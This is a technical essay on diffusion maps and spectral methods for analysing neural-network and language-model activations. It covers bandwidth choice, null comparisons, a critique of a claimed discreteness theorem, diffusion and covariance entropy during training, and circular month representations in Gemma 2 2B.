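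- **Strong signal.** If the variance grows at least as fast as n, the leading eigenvalues approximate those of the clean data, after a shift and a change of scale. For a very strong signal, a bandwidth of p is too narrow and all the weights between different points vanish.

Counting the eigenvalues that stand out from the bulk can therefore overstate the number of directions in the signal. Ding and Wu correct the narrow bandwidth by setting it from a quantile of the distances between points, which supports the common practice of using the median. They also cite evidence that removing self-weights helps with noisy data.

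### Sparse graphs and uneven samples

A k-nearest-neighbour graph can be disconnected, and each separate piece contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1, whether it has a handful of points or thousands. As the number of points n grows, the graph stays connected if k is of the order of ln n, but von Luxburg warns that this limiting result gives little guidance for a fixed sample. Grindrod and colleagues note that k must grow faster than ln n for the spectrum to converge to that of the underlying shape.

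The graph can split into separate pieces even with 64 neighbours per token, the number used in *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals*, although this is well above ln n, which is about 8 for 3,000 tokens. For example, 65 nearly identical tokens could fill one another's neighbour lists, and they would form a separate piece unless some other token had one of them among its own 64 neighbours. An analyst should count the connected pieces directly, which is easy, before interpreting any eigenvalue. When several eigenvalues equal 1, a solver returns arbitrary mixtures of their eigenvectors, so a single eigenvector need not correspond to a single piece.

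Uneven sampling causes a similar problem for a kernel with a fixed bandwidth. If an outlier's weights with all other points add up to 0.01, the walk leaves it on 1% of steps, and by Cheeger's inequality λ₁ is at least 0.98. Ten such outliers, far from one another, can add ten eigenvalues near 1. A thinly sampled stretch within a continuous range also pushes an eigenvalue toward 1, because the walk rarely crosses it. For example, prompts about temperature that mostly describe freezing or boiling water could look like two groups even if the model represents temperature as one smooth scale. Setting α = 1 reduces the effect of uneven sampling, but adding prompts about lukewarm water would be a more direct test.

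Small samples make all these problems worse. Choosing the largest gap gives a number of groups for any data set, even one with no groups, and with few points the gaps vary a lot by chance.

### Null comparisons

A spectrum means little without a comparison that shows what it would look like if the supposed structure were absent. Two artificial data sets are especially useful:

| Comparison data | What they preserve | What they remove |
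|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate shuffled separately across the points | The distribution of values in each coordinate | Relations between coordinates |
| Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | The variance along every direction, and all correlations | Clusters, loops and other curved shapes |

If the Gaussian data give the same spectrum, the diffusion map shows nothing that PCA would miss. These data are simple to generate, even when there are more coordinates than points. To make one new point, one subtracts the mean from each of the n activations, multiplies each result by its own random draw from a standard normal distribution, adds up the products, divides by √n and adds the mean back. Repeating this n times with fresh draws gives a new cloud.

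The shuffled data are a weaker test because a single coordinate whose values form two clumps still has both clumps after shuffling. The result also depends on the choice of axes, even though the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning.

The artificial comparison clouds must go through the same steps as the activations, including length normalisation and the rule for choosing the bandwidth. With 99 artificial clouds, an eigenvalue or gap from the activations has about a 1% chance of exceeding all 99 artificial values under the null hypothesis. An analyst who searches many gaps for the most striking one should do the same search in each artificial cloud.

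Two further checks use the real activations. The first is to repeat the analysis at several bandwidths to see whether a gap appears at more than one setting. Reddy did this for class persistence, using four bandwidths. The second is to repeat the analysis on random subsets to see how much the results depend on the sample. Drawing the subsets without replacement is safer than using the usual bootstrap, which can draw the same point more than once. Exact copies have the maximum weight with each other and form artificial groups. If many prompts share a template, or many tokens come from one document, the analyst should leave out whole templates or documents at a time.

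### How covariance spectra differ

Research on language models more often uses the spectrum of the covariance matrix. Ettori (2026) explains in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* that a few large eigenvalues in this spectrum mean that most of the variance lies in a few directions. Doubling every activation multiplies these eigenvalues by four, but leaves the eigenvalues of P unchanged if the bandwidth is set from the median distance.

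The two spectra also measure different kinds of dimension. A curve that winds through 100 dimensions can have 100 sizeable covariance eigenvalues, but its intrinsic dimension is 1, and that is the dimension used in Weyl's law.

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the covariance eigenvalues of feed-forward activations as a power law, with the k-th largest eigenvalue proportional to 1/k^s. For models such as LLaMA, s is typically about 1.1 to 1.3. With s = 1.2 and 4,096 directions, the first direction would hold about 22% of the variance. This exponent should not be used in Weyl's law, because it describes how variance is spread over directions, not how a walk moves between points.

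Covariance spectra have a convenient null model, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues expected from noise. *EigenTrack* (2025), which tries to detect false statements as a model generates them, compares the covariance spectrum of recent activations with this law. Its hypothesis is that the spectrum moves closer to the noise baseline when the model makes things up. The same baseline can't be applied directly to P, because the kernel shifts and rescales the bulk of the spectrum and can add outliers of its own.

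### Does a discrete spectrum make meaning discrete?

Wyss (2025), in *How to Tame Your LLM*, draws a much larger conclusion from eigenvalues, which is that a language model's continuous activations are equivalent to a finite system of symbols. The argument treats the model as a "continuous state machine", whose state moves through a space M as it generates text. A transfer operator, also called P, plays the part of the Markov matrix for this infinite set of states. Wyss assumes that:

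- M is compact, meaning closed and bounded;
- the map from one state to the next is smooth, with a bounded rate of change;
- the process settles into a single long-run distribution;
- P is a compact operator, with a discrete list of eigenvalues that shrink to zero.

According to the theorem, a finite number r of eigenvalues are large and the rest are much smaller. The r leading eigenfunctions divide M into r "basins" of stable meaning. Wyss also argues that these basins coincide with regions that have simple definitions in a certain branch of logic.

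A finite r proves very little, because every compact operator has finitely many eigenvalues above any positive threshold. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... has ten values of at least 0.1 and a hundred of at least 0.01, with no natural cutoff. A gap after eigenvalue r would be informative, but none of the assumptions guarantees one at any useful r. Wyss's proposition about the collapse of the spectrum assumes that the gap exists.

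Even a large gap between eigenvalues would not mean that the states are discrete. A particle that moves at random along a line segment and bounces off the ends satisfies the assumptions, and if its steps are long enough, its eigenvalues are about 1, 0.37, 0.018 and 0.0001. The eigenvalues drop sharply after the second, yet the segment has no natural divisions.

Wyss's rule for finding basins makes this worse. It assigns each state to the eigenfunction with the largest absolute value there. On the segment, with r = 2, the constant eigenfunction has the larger absolute value in the middle half and the other eigenfunction has it in the two outer quarters, so the rule puts opposite ends in the same basin. The rule also fails on data that do have two clear groups. In the four-point example, the leading eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). They have the same absolute value at every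 point, so the rule cannot separate the pairs.

The assumption that P is compact is doubtful for language models. Wyss justifies it for random text generation by supposing that the next state has a continuous probability density. But a model picks its next token from a finite vocabulary, so each state has only finitely many possible next states, and their distribution has no density. For generation without randomness, Wyss's claim that averages of P over several steps are always compact fails for the smooth map that leaves every state unchanged. Each average is then the identity operator, which is not compact on an infinite-dimensional space.

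The link to logic has a similar weakness. Wyss intersects the basins with the logically simple regions to get a finer division that fits both. Any two finite divisions of a space have such a common refinement, so its existence doesn't show that the basins and the logically simple regions coincide. The number of regions, though finite, could also be extremely large.

Wyss tested the theory with short English sentences of six kinds: mathematical, scientific, narrative, affective, instructional and factual. Wyss used a sentence encoder, which does not generate text, to turn each sentence into one vector, then built a Markov matrix from the distances between the vectors, using one fixed bandwidth. The theorem is about how a model's state moves during generation, but this matrix describes only which sentences are similar.

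In the introduction, Wyss claims six dominant dimensions of meaning, which is also the number of sentence types in the experiment. The experiment found three basins, so it neither recovered the sentence types nor supported the claim. If it had found six, the obvious explanation would have been that they were the six types Wyss put in. Wyss does not report how the three basins relate to the six types.

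The three basins were also unstable. Resampling gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.504, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Simple classifiers predicted a sentence's basin with about 90% accuracy, which Wyss takes as evidence that the basins have simple boundaries. But the basin labels were calculated from the same vectors the classifiers used, and high accuracy is easy to reach if one basin holds most of the sentences. Wyss reports no sample size or null spectrum and uses only one bandwidth.

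A better experiment could sample ordinary text instead of choosing sentences from separate categories, which creates gaps between the categories before any model is involved. It could record the activations of a model that generates text, then check whether a gap in the eigenvalues remains as the sample grows and whether it is absent from Gaussian data with the same covariance. A gap that passed both checks would be evidence of groups that a walk on the activations rarely leaves. Testing whether the model treats all the states in a group as having the same meaning would need a separate experiment on its behaviour.

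## Diffusion entropy and networks followed through training

A network's spectrum changes with each epoch (pass through its training data), and researchers often track these changes by reducing each spectrum to a single number, its entropy. Some compute the entropy from the eigenvalues of the Markov matrix P and others from those of the covariance matrix, and the two entropies can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations.

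### Diffusion spectral entropy

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy*, raise each eigenvalue of P to the power t and divide the results by their total, which gives shares that add up to one:

pₗ = |λₗ|ᵗ / Σⱼ |λⱼ|ᵗ

Diffusion spectral entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

S(t) = −Σₗ pₗ ln pₗ

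The diffusion entropy S is zero if one eigenvalue accounts for the whole total, and ln n if all n eigenvalues contribute equally. The quantity e^S is an effective number of eigenvalues.

In the four-point example, the eigenvalues 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 2, so their shares at t = 1 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 1.17 nats.

| t | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of eigenvalues |
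|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

A reported entropy can therefore be interpreted only if the diffusion time t and the base of the logarithm are known. The code that Yale University released for the measure uses base 2, so an entropy of 1.17 nats is reported as 1.69 bits.

Liao and colleagues prove that, as t grows, the entropy approaches ln k if the data form k well-separated clusters, and zero if the walk can reach any point from any other. A Gaussian kernel links every pair of points, so the entropy eventually approaches zero and can at most level off near ln k before then.

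Suppose 1,000 points form ten equal groups. The walk stays put on about 30% of steps, leaves its group on about 1%, and otherwise moves to a random member of its group. Nine eigenvalues are then about 0.99 and 990 are about 0.3.

| t | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 6.9 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.004 |
| Effective number | 980 | 160 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 1.0 |

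The plateau at ln 10 = 2.3 correctly indicates 10 groups. The four-point example has no such plateau, because its entropy passes ln 2 = 0.69 between t = 2 and t = 3 without slowing down.

Yale's code uses t = 1 by default and comes with the suggestion to choose t so that about 1% of the eigenvalues, once raised to the power t, remain above 0.01. This rule can allow very different entropies. In the ten-group example, every t from 4 to 458 satisfies it, and the entropy falls from 5.1 to 0.5 over that range. With only 100 points, 1% is a single eigenvalue, that of the constant eigenvector, so the rule pushes the entropy towards zero.

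### PHATE and the knee of the entropy curve

The visualisation method PHATE chooses t by computing the entropy for a range of values and taking the knee of the curve, the point where the entropy stops falling steeply and starts falling slowly. In the ten-group example, the knee is near t = 8, when the contrasts within groups have almost disappeared but the contrasts between groups remain. The four-point curve has no clear knee, so any t chosen from it would be somewhat arbitrary.

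PHATE then compares the logarithms of the t-step probabilities:

Φₜ(i, j) = ‖log Pᵗ(i, ·) − log Pᵗ(j, ·)‖

Here Pᵗ(i, ·) is row i of Pᵗ. Taking logarithms makes the distance depend on ratios of probabilities instead of differences, so a change from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.05 to 0.5. Abel and colleagues explain that this prevents nearest neighbours from dominating the distance. In the four-point example at t = 1, points in different pairs are 3.8 times as far apart as points in the same pair by this measure, compared with 2.2 times for diffusion distance. However, small errors in very low probabilities also count for more.

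The last step is multidimensional scaling, which places the points in two or three dimensions so that the distances between them match Φₜ as closely as possible. By contrast, a diffusion map cut to two coordinates drops the information in the other eigenvectors.

### Hidden units as points

M-PHATE, the method in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, represents each hidden unit at each epoch by its activations on a fixed set of inputs, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The kernel links units that respond similarly in the same epoch, and it links each unit to itself at other epochs. All other kernel weights are zero, so the random walk needs more than one step to get from one unit at epoch 1 to a different unit at epoch 50.

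In two-dimensional pictures of a small digit classifier, M-PHATE preserved 26% of each unit's ten nearest neighbours within the same epoch, compared with 19% for a diffusion map built from the same kernel.

The researchers used M-PHATE to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They trained networks on five pairs of digits in turn, under three conditions. In "task" learning each pair had its own outputs, in "domain" learning all pairs shared two outputs, and in "class" learning the network chose among all ten digits. They grouped the units by their positions in the M-PHATE plot before and after each switch to a new pair, then measured how well the two groupings agreed using the adjusted Rand index. The table gives results for rehearsal of old examples and for the optimisers Adagrad and Adam.

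| Condition | Final loss: rehearsal, Adagrad, Adam | Agreement: rehearsal, Adagrad, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.05, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.74, 0.77, 0.72 |
| Domain | 0.71, 0.46, 1.06 | 0.72, 0.77, 0.74 |
| Class | 2.90, 1.88, 4.16 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.47 |

Networks whose units kept their groupings had lower losses, with a correlation of about −0.94, but nearly all of this comes from the class condition. Among the other six results the correlation is −0.12. Losses for two-way and ten-way choices also aren't on the same scale. There may still be a collapse at each switch in class learning, where Adam had both the lowest agreement and the highest loss.

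A second experiment compared eight ways of training a digit classifier, including training on random labels. The more widely the units spread out in the picture, the smaller the gap between training and validation loss, with a rank correlation of −0.98 across only eight conditions. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* later called this kind of spread "entropy", but it is different from the entropy of the eigenvalues.

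### Entropy during the training of image classifiers

Liao and colleagues measured diffusion spectral entropy after each epoch in three convolutional networks and three vision transformers, using the activations in the second-to-last layer. They trained the networks on three image collections, either with correct labels, with random labels, or with a contrastive method that uses no labels. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

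The entropy rose as the networks learned to classify images, which fits the idea that training separates the classes into clusters. It rose similarly when the networks memorised random labels, so a rise in entropy is not evidence that a network has learned anything general.

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Data Diffusion Spectra* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), reported the opposite, that entropy fell during successful training and held steady or rose when the labels were corrupted. Liu (2024), in *A Novel Entropy and Mutual Information Measure for High Dimensional Data*, describes the two papers as versions of one work but doesn't mention the reversal. The starting entropy may explain the difference, since the later paper found that entropy falls before rising when it starts high.

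The size of the activations could also explain some of these trends. With a fixed bandwidth, the default in Yale's code, scaling up all the activations weakens the links between points and raises the entropy. If the four-point example uses a Gaussian kernel, doubling every activation reduces the weight between partners from 0.6 to 0.13 and the weight between pairs from 0.2 to 0.0016. The entropy at t = 1 rises from 1.17 to 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39, even though the arrangement of the points is the same.

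This matters for Liao and colleagues' suggestion to start training at low entropy. They drew a ResNet's initial convolutional weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.01. The entropy started near its maximum with the larger weights and near zero with the smaller ones, and the networks with smaller weights learned faster and performed better. But smaller weights tend to produce smaller activations, so the entropy may only have reflected the scale of the weights, which can affect training for other reasons.

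A high power of P does not always remove noise, because too narrow a bandwidth puts every eigenvalue near 1. For 1,000 points with 2,048 independent coordinates of variance 1, the code's default bandwidth, equivalent to ε = 200, gives a typical pair of points a weight of about one in a billion. Reducing the entropy much below its maximum would then take around a million steps.

Liao and colleagues specify density normalisation with α = 1/2, but to save time their code takes the eigenvalues from the symmetric matrix that precedes the final row normalisation. Those are the eigenvalues of the ordinary walk, with α = 0, and they differ slightly. In the example of three points on a line, the second eigenvalue is 0.60 instead of 0.62.

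A related measure, diffusion spectral mutual information, does distinguish learning from memorisation. It is calculated by subtracting the average entropy within each class from the entropy of random samples of the same size drawn from all the points. It rose during training with correct labels and stayed near zero with random ones. Across 962 pretrained image models, it correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification.

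### Comparing 600 trained networks

Abel and colleagues compared trained networks instead of following individual ones through training. They trained 200 simple fully connected networks on handwritten digits, and 200 small convolutional networks and 200 ResNet-9s on CIFAR-10. Within each type, the networks had the same initial weights but different learning rates, momentum and weight decay. The points were the activations for 100 test images.

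Entropy increased with test accuracy in all three types. However, Abel and colleagues report using t = 0, which raises every eigenvalue to the power zero, so the formula gives ln 100 = 4.61 for every network. Their reported entropies vary, so they must have computed something else, but they do not say what. They justify t = 0 by the low noise in the data. Since higher powers are meant to remove noise, they probably left the eigenvalues unchanged, which is t = 1 in the formula. They may instead have used an option in Yale's code that ignores t, such as the entropy of the individual entries of P.

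At t = 1 the result would be weak evidence of clusters. Abel and colleagues used the same bandwidth, equivalent to ε = 0.5, for every network, so a general expansion of the cloud of points would raise the entropy even if the classes were no more distinct. Both the distance between class centres and the spread within classes did increase with accuracy. Their better evidence for clusters comes from ordinary hierarchical clustering, which doesn't depend on the overall scale. Its agreement with the true labels explained 71% to 92% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the type of network.

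The researchers also used PHATE to map the networks themselves from the differences between their Markov matrices. The ten most accurate digit classifiers were close together: the average distance between them was 0.08 times the average over all 200 networks. When they compared tables of raw distances instead, the ratio was 0.23. They conclude that good networks arrive at similar representations. But the shared initial weights make similarity more likely, and the fixed bandwidth may exaggerate it. If the images are far apart relative to the bandwidth in two networks, both Markov matrices are close to the identity and hence to each other, even if the networks arrange the images differently.

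### Effective rank in language models

More recent work on language models computes entropy from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) divides each eigenvalue by their sum, takes the Shannon entropy and reports its exponential, known as the effective rank or RankMe. It ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to the number of coordinates d, when every direction has equal variance. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) instead divides the entropy by ln d, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for networks of any width.

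Unlike diffusion spectral entropy, effective rank has no bandwidth or diffusion time to choose, and doubling every activation leaves it unchanged.

Li and colleagues measured the last-layer activation at the final token of about 10,000 text sequences, using saved versions of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models from throughout pretraining. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

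1. **Warm-up.** The rank collapsed while the learning rate was increasing, and the models produced repetitive text.
2. **Expansion.** The rank grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, and this match peaked near the end of the phase.
3. **Compression.** The rank fell as variance became concentrated in the leading directions. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, made most of its gains here.

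The pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in both the intermediate layers and the last layer. The sequence isn't strict, though, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression later in training.

A small mathematical model reproduced the phases when some tokens were much more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. Removing either condition eliminated the compression phase, as did replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error. Real models meet both conditions, so the explanation is plausible for them, but the small model is linear, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

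Li and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model through later training. The effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and during training on human preferences between answers, then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model solved more problems after reinforcement learning than before it when given 16 attempts, but fewer when given 256. They suggest that the fall in rank reflects less varied answers.

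Low-variance directions can still be important to the model. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading directions in Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 84% to 23%. Its accuracy was 85% when they removed only those ten.

### Why the two entropies can disagree

Effective rank depends on how many directions the cloud extends in, while diffusion entropy depends on which points are neighbours. To put numbers on the earlier case of a curve that winds through 100 dimensions, let an angle θ go once around a circle in 1,000 equal steps, and give each point 100 coordinates:

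cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 50θ, sin 50θ

The coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective rank is 100, the highest possible. Yet the points form a single closed curve. The squared distance between consecutive points on the curve is about 1.7, while for most other pairs it is close to 100. A narrow kernel therefore links each point mainly to the ones just before and after it, as it would on a straight line.

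Suppose a random walk on a circle of 1,000 points stays put half the time and otherwise moves to one of the two adjacent points. Once the diffusion time t is fairly large, the effective number of diffusion eigenvalues is about 930/√t. The formula is almost the same for 1,000 points on a straight line. For ten tight clusters spaced along a line, the diffusion entropy shows the groups but the effective rank does not.

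| Arrangement of 1,000 points | Effective rank of covariance | Effective number of diffusion eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | about 10 at t = 10,000 |
| Closed curve through 100 dimensions | 100 | about 9 at t = 10,000 |
| Ten tight clusters along a line | about 1 | about 10 on the plateau |

So straightening a curve could reduce the effective rank from 100 to 1 and barely change the diffusion entropy. The fall in rank during the compression phase could also happen while most activations keep the same neighbours, or while groups of activations merge. Computing diffusion entropy on the same saved models would help distinguish these cases, if the bandwidth is scaled to the median distance and the analysis covers a range of diffusion times t.

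## Eigenvectors as coordinates, compared with principal components

Diffusion maps and PCA both produce ranked coordinates, and most plots show only the first two, so the ranking largely determines what a reader sees.

### Slow contrasts and large variances

PCA ranks its coordinates by variance, while a diffusion map ranks them by how slowly they decay as the random walk takes more steps. Suppose two parallel lines lie one unit apart, each 10 units long with 100 evenly spaced points. About 97% of the variance is along the lines, so the first principal component gives a point's position along its line and the second separates the two lines.

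The order of the diffusion coordinates depends on the bandwidth ε. With ε = 0.1, the walk almost never crosses the gap between the lines. The eigenvector that separates the lines has an eigenvalue of 0.9999 and comes first, ahead of the slowest eigenvector that varies along them, which has 0.997. With ε = 0.5, the separating eigenvector's eigenvalue falls to 0.76, and it comes fifth, behind four eigenvectors that vary along the lines and have eigenvalues above 0.8. A plot of the first two diffusion coordinates would then not show the separation, although PCA's first two components show it clearly.

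A principal component is also a straight direction in activation space. A researcher can project a new activation onto it, or add the direction to the residual stream and see how the model's output changes. A diffusion coordinate has values only at the sampled points. The usual way to place a new point x is the Nyström extension:

ψ(x) = (1/λ) Σⱼ P(x, j) ψ(j)

This averages the coordinates of the sampled points near x and divides by the eigenvalue. For a point already in the sample, it reduces to Pψ = λψ.

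### Evenly spaced points on a circle

Let n points lie at equal intervals around a circle, with point j at angle θⱼ. The kernel weight between two points depends only on how many places apart they are, so the probability p(d) of a step of d places is the same everywhere, and p(d) = p(−d). Applying P to the pattern cos(kθ) gives

Σ_d p(d) cos(kθⱼ + 2πkd/n) = [Σ_d p(d) cos(2πkd/n)] cos(kθⱼ)

The sine terms cancel because steps of d and −d are equally likely. The pattern cos(kθ) is therefore an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue. By the same calculation, sin(kθ) is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

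The points' scores on each principal component also form an eigenvector of a matrix, the one containing the dot products between centred activations. If those dot products also depend only on how many places apart two points are, the same calculation applies. Both methods then give sines and cosines as coordinates, and plotting the k = 1 pair gives a circle.

*Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* therefore describes PCA as the special case of diffusion geometry for symmetric, evenly sampled data. The two methods have the same eigenvectors for such data, but not always in the same order. Suppose the month at angle θ has the four coordinates cos θ, sin θ, 1.5 cos 2θ and 1.5 sin 2θ. PCA puts the 2θ pair first because it is larger, so a plot of the first two components goes round twice a year and puts January and July at the same point. A diffusion map with ε = 1 puts the θ pair first, with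 an eigenvalue of 0.94 against 0.93 for the 2θ pair.

### Repeated harmonics

A flat strip is a harder case for diffusion maps than a circle. Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning*, start from the exact solution for the Laplacian on a strip of length L₁ and width L₂. Its patterns and their rates of decay are

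φ(x, y) = cos(k₁πx/L₁) cos(k₂πy/L₂)

μ = (k₁π/L₁)² + (k₂π/L₂)²

where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers. A diffusion map lists the patterns with the smallest μ first. The pattern (1, 0) gives position along the strip and (0, 1) gives position across it. But if the strip is more than twice as long as it is wide, (2, 0) comes before (0, 1), so the second coordinate describes the length again.

Since cos 2a = 2 cos² a − 1, this second coordinate is a function of the first, and plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The second axis separates moderate cases from extreme ones, but it is not a new feature because it adds no information to the first. In the first worked example, with three points on a line, ψ₂ was also a function of the first coordinate.

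According to *Selecting the independent coordinates of manifolds with large aspect ratios* (Chen and Meilă, 2019), the width of a strip with length L₁ and width L₂ first appears at coordinate L₁/L₂, rounded up. For a strip 9.5 times as long as it is wide, that is the tenth coordinate. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the continuous strip has the same problem.

Dsilva and colleagues detect repeats by trying to predict each eigenvector from the earlier ones. They fit a separate linear regression around each point, leave that point out of the fit, and compare the prediction with the true value. An error near zero indicates a repeat. On a circle, this test rejects cos 2θ but keeps sin θ, because each value of cos θ corresponds to two opposite values of sin θ.

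Chen and Meilă instead look for a set of eigenvectors that together vary in as many independent directions as the data have, with a penalty for eigenvectors that vary quickly. Their method needs the intrinsic dimension as an input, and it can still select coordinates in which the map crosses itself. Running either test would be sensible before interpreting ψ₂, for example in the map of personas in Llama 3.1 70B.

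### The months of the year in Gemma 2 2B

*Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* compares PCA and diffusion maps in two experiments on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The first uses the month prompts described earlier, 30 for each month. Both methods arranged the months in a circle. The circle appeared at layer 4 with PCA, but only in later layers and less symmetrically with the diffusion map.

The author's explanation is that PCA requires only the overall layout to be circular, while a diffusion map also requires each month's activations to be closer to those of neighbouring months than to those of distant months. This local order may take more layers to develop. The adaptive bandwidth also responds to uneven density, which could distort the circle.

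The number of neighbours could also explain the delay. Each prompt has 29 others with the same month, so a graph with 29 or fewer neighbours per prompt could link prompts only within the same month, and the walk would then contain no information about calendar order. With 64 neighbours, the number used in the essay's persona experiment, at least 35 must come from other months. Repeating the layer 4 analysis with several neighbour counts would show whether the local order is really missing there.

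The experiment also included control prompts with "may" as a verb, such as "One may wonder about the outcome". PCA separated these from the months. The diffusion map, using the Nyström extension, put them in a tight cluster near the centre of the circle. The author takes this as the expected result for points with no real affinity to any month. It also follows from the formula, because a new point's step probabilities add up to one however far away it is, and if they are spread evenly over the months, the average of the months' coordinates is zero.

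A position near the centre therefore shows only that a walk starting there is about equally likely to reach any of the months. Also, the example prompt ends with "outcome", so if its activation came from the last token too, the experiment compared month names with "outcome" rather than with the verb "may".

### Three arithmetic operations

The second experiment tests a case without circular symmetry. The author filled ten templates, such as "The answer to {} {} {} is", with pairs of numbers from 3 to 6 and one of three operations: addition, multiplication or exponentiation. The activations came from the final token, just before the model would answer. At layer 20, the first two principal components gave three diffuse, partly overlapping groups, while the first two diffusion coordinates gave three tight clusters arranged like a tripod.

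The author measured the separation with the F-ratio, which compares the spread between categories with the spread within them:

SS_B = Σ_c n_c ‖z̄_c − z̄‖²

SS_W = Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖zᵢ − z̄_c‖²

F = [SS_B / (k − 1)] / [SS_W / (N − k)]

Here zᵢ is the position of point i in the two-dimensional plot, z̄_c is the mean of the n_c points in category c, and z̄ is the mean of all N points. There are k = 3 categories. If the labels were unrelated to the positions, F would be about 1.

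The diffusion map had the higher F-ratio in nearly every layer, and its advantage was largest in the early layers. The author suggests that the operation already affects which activations are neighbours in these layers but accounts for too little variance to appear in the first two principal components.

The F-ratio tends to favour diffusion coordinates, even when they add no information. Suppose 100 points lie on a line in two groups, half spread evenly between −3 and −1 and half between 1 and 3. Their positions have an F-ratio of over 1,000. A narrow kernel makes the diffusion coordinate ψ₁ almost constant within each group, which shrinks the within-group sum of squares and raises the F-ratio much further, although a cut at zero on the original positions already separates the groups perfectly. A better test would be to count how many new prompts fall nearest to prompts with the same operation.

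The comparison also leaves out the other principal components. The operation could be clear in the third or fourth component of an early layer, or along a direction that combines many components. A linear classifier trained on some templates and tested on others would detect this. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) test for shapes in a similar way in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They specify the distances that a circle, a line or a set of clusters would produce, fit a linear projection to match them, and measure the error on held-out activations. They warn that different shapes often get similar scores, so they add significance tests.

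The activations just before the answer could also form three clusters because the model is preparing answers of different sizes. With numbers from 3 to 6, sums range from 6 to 12, products from 9 to 36, and powers from 27 to 46,656. Using larger numbers for addition, so that the answers overlap more, would help separate the two explanations. It would also be useful to test whether the advantage over PCA persists at other bandwidths and when both methods use activations scaled to length one.

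### Why calendar words form circles

The circle of months probably comes from the text on which models train. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain it using how often pairs of words appear near each other. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the words' separate frequencies, they define

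Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

This is zero if the words occur independently and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Earlier work showed that word2vec, a method that gives each word one fixed vector, approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of M.

In Wikipedia, M for two months depends mainly on the interval between them. January and March, for example, have about the same value as June and August. The table of months therefore has the same symmetry as the evenly spaced circle, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

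The symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that the single loop comes first, as the example with January on top of July showed. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and σ is the distance over which co-occurrence decays, the variance of the pair with k cycles per year is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²π²k²)

The eigenvalue always decreases with k, so the pair of eigenvectors that traces a single loop comes first. The next pair bends the circle into the saddle shape seen in three-dimensional plots.

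The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, which removed the information from sentences that mention two months. They computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They attribute the result to the many other words that are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often with December, and "beach" with August. Adding a few such words to the altered table of months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

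The proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers, though activations from Gemma 2 2B have the predicted shape. The theory also doesn't cover some effects of context. When the prompt was a single month, "May" stayed out of place at every layer, presumably because the word has another meaning, but the distortion faded in deeper layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords. They also tested the theory on the months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, where a table that depends only on the interval explained 87% of the variation in M. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

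A circle in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it to calculate. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but works out "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition, then converts the sum, 14, back to a month in its late layers.

The space between neighbouring points may also have no meaning in the model. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved a layer 2 activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

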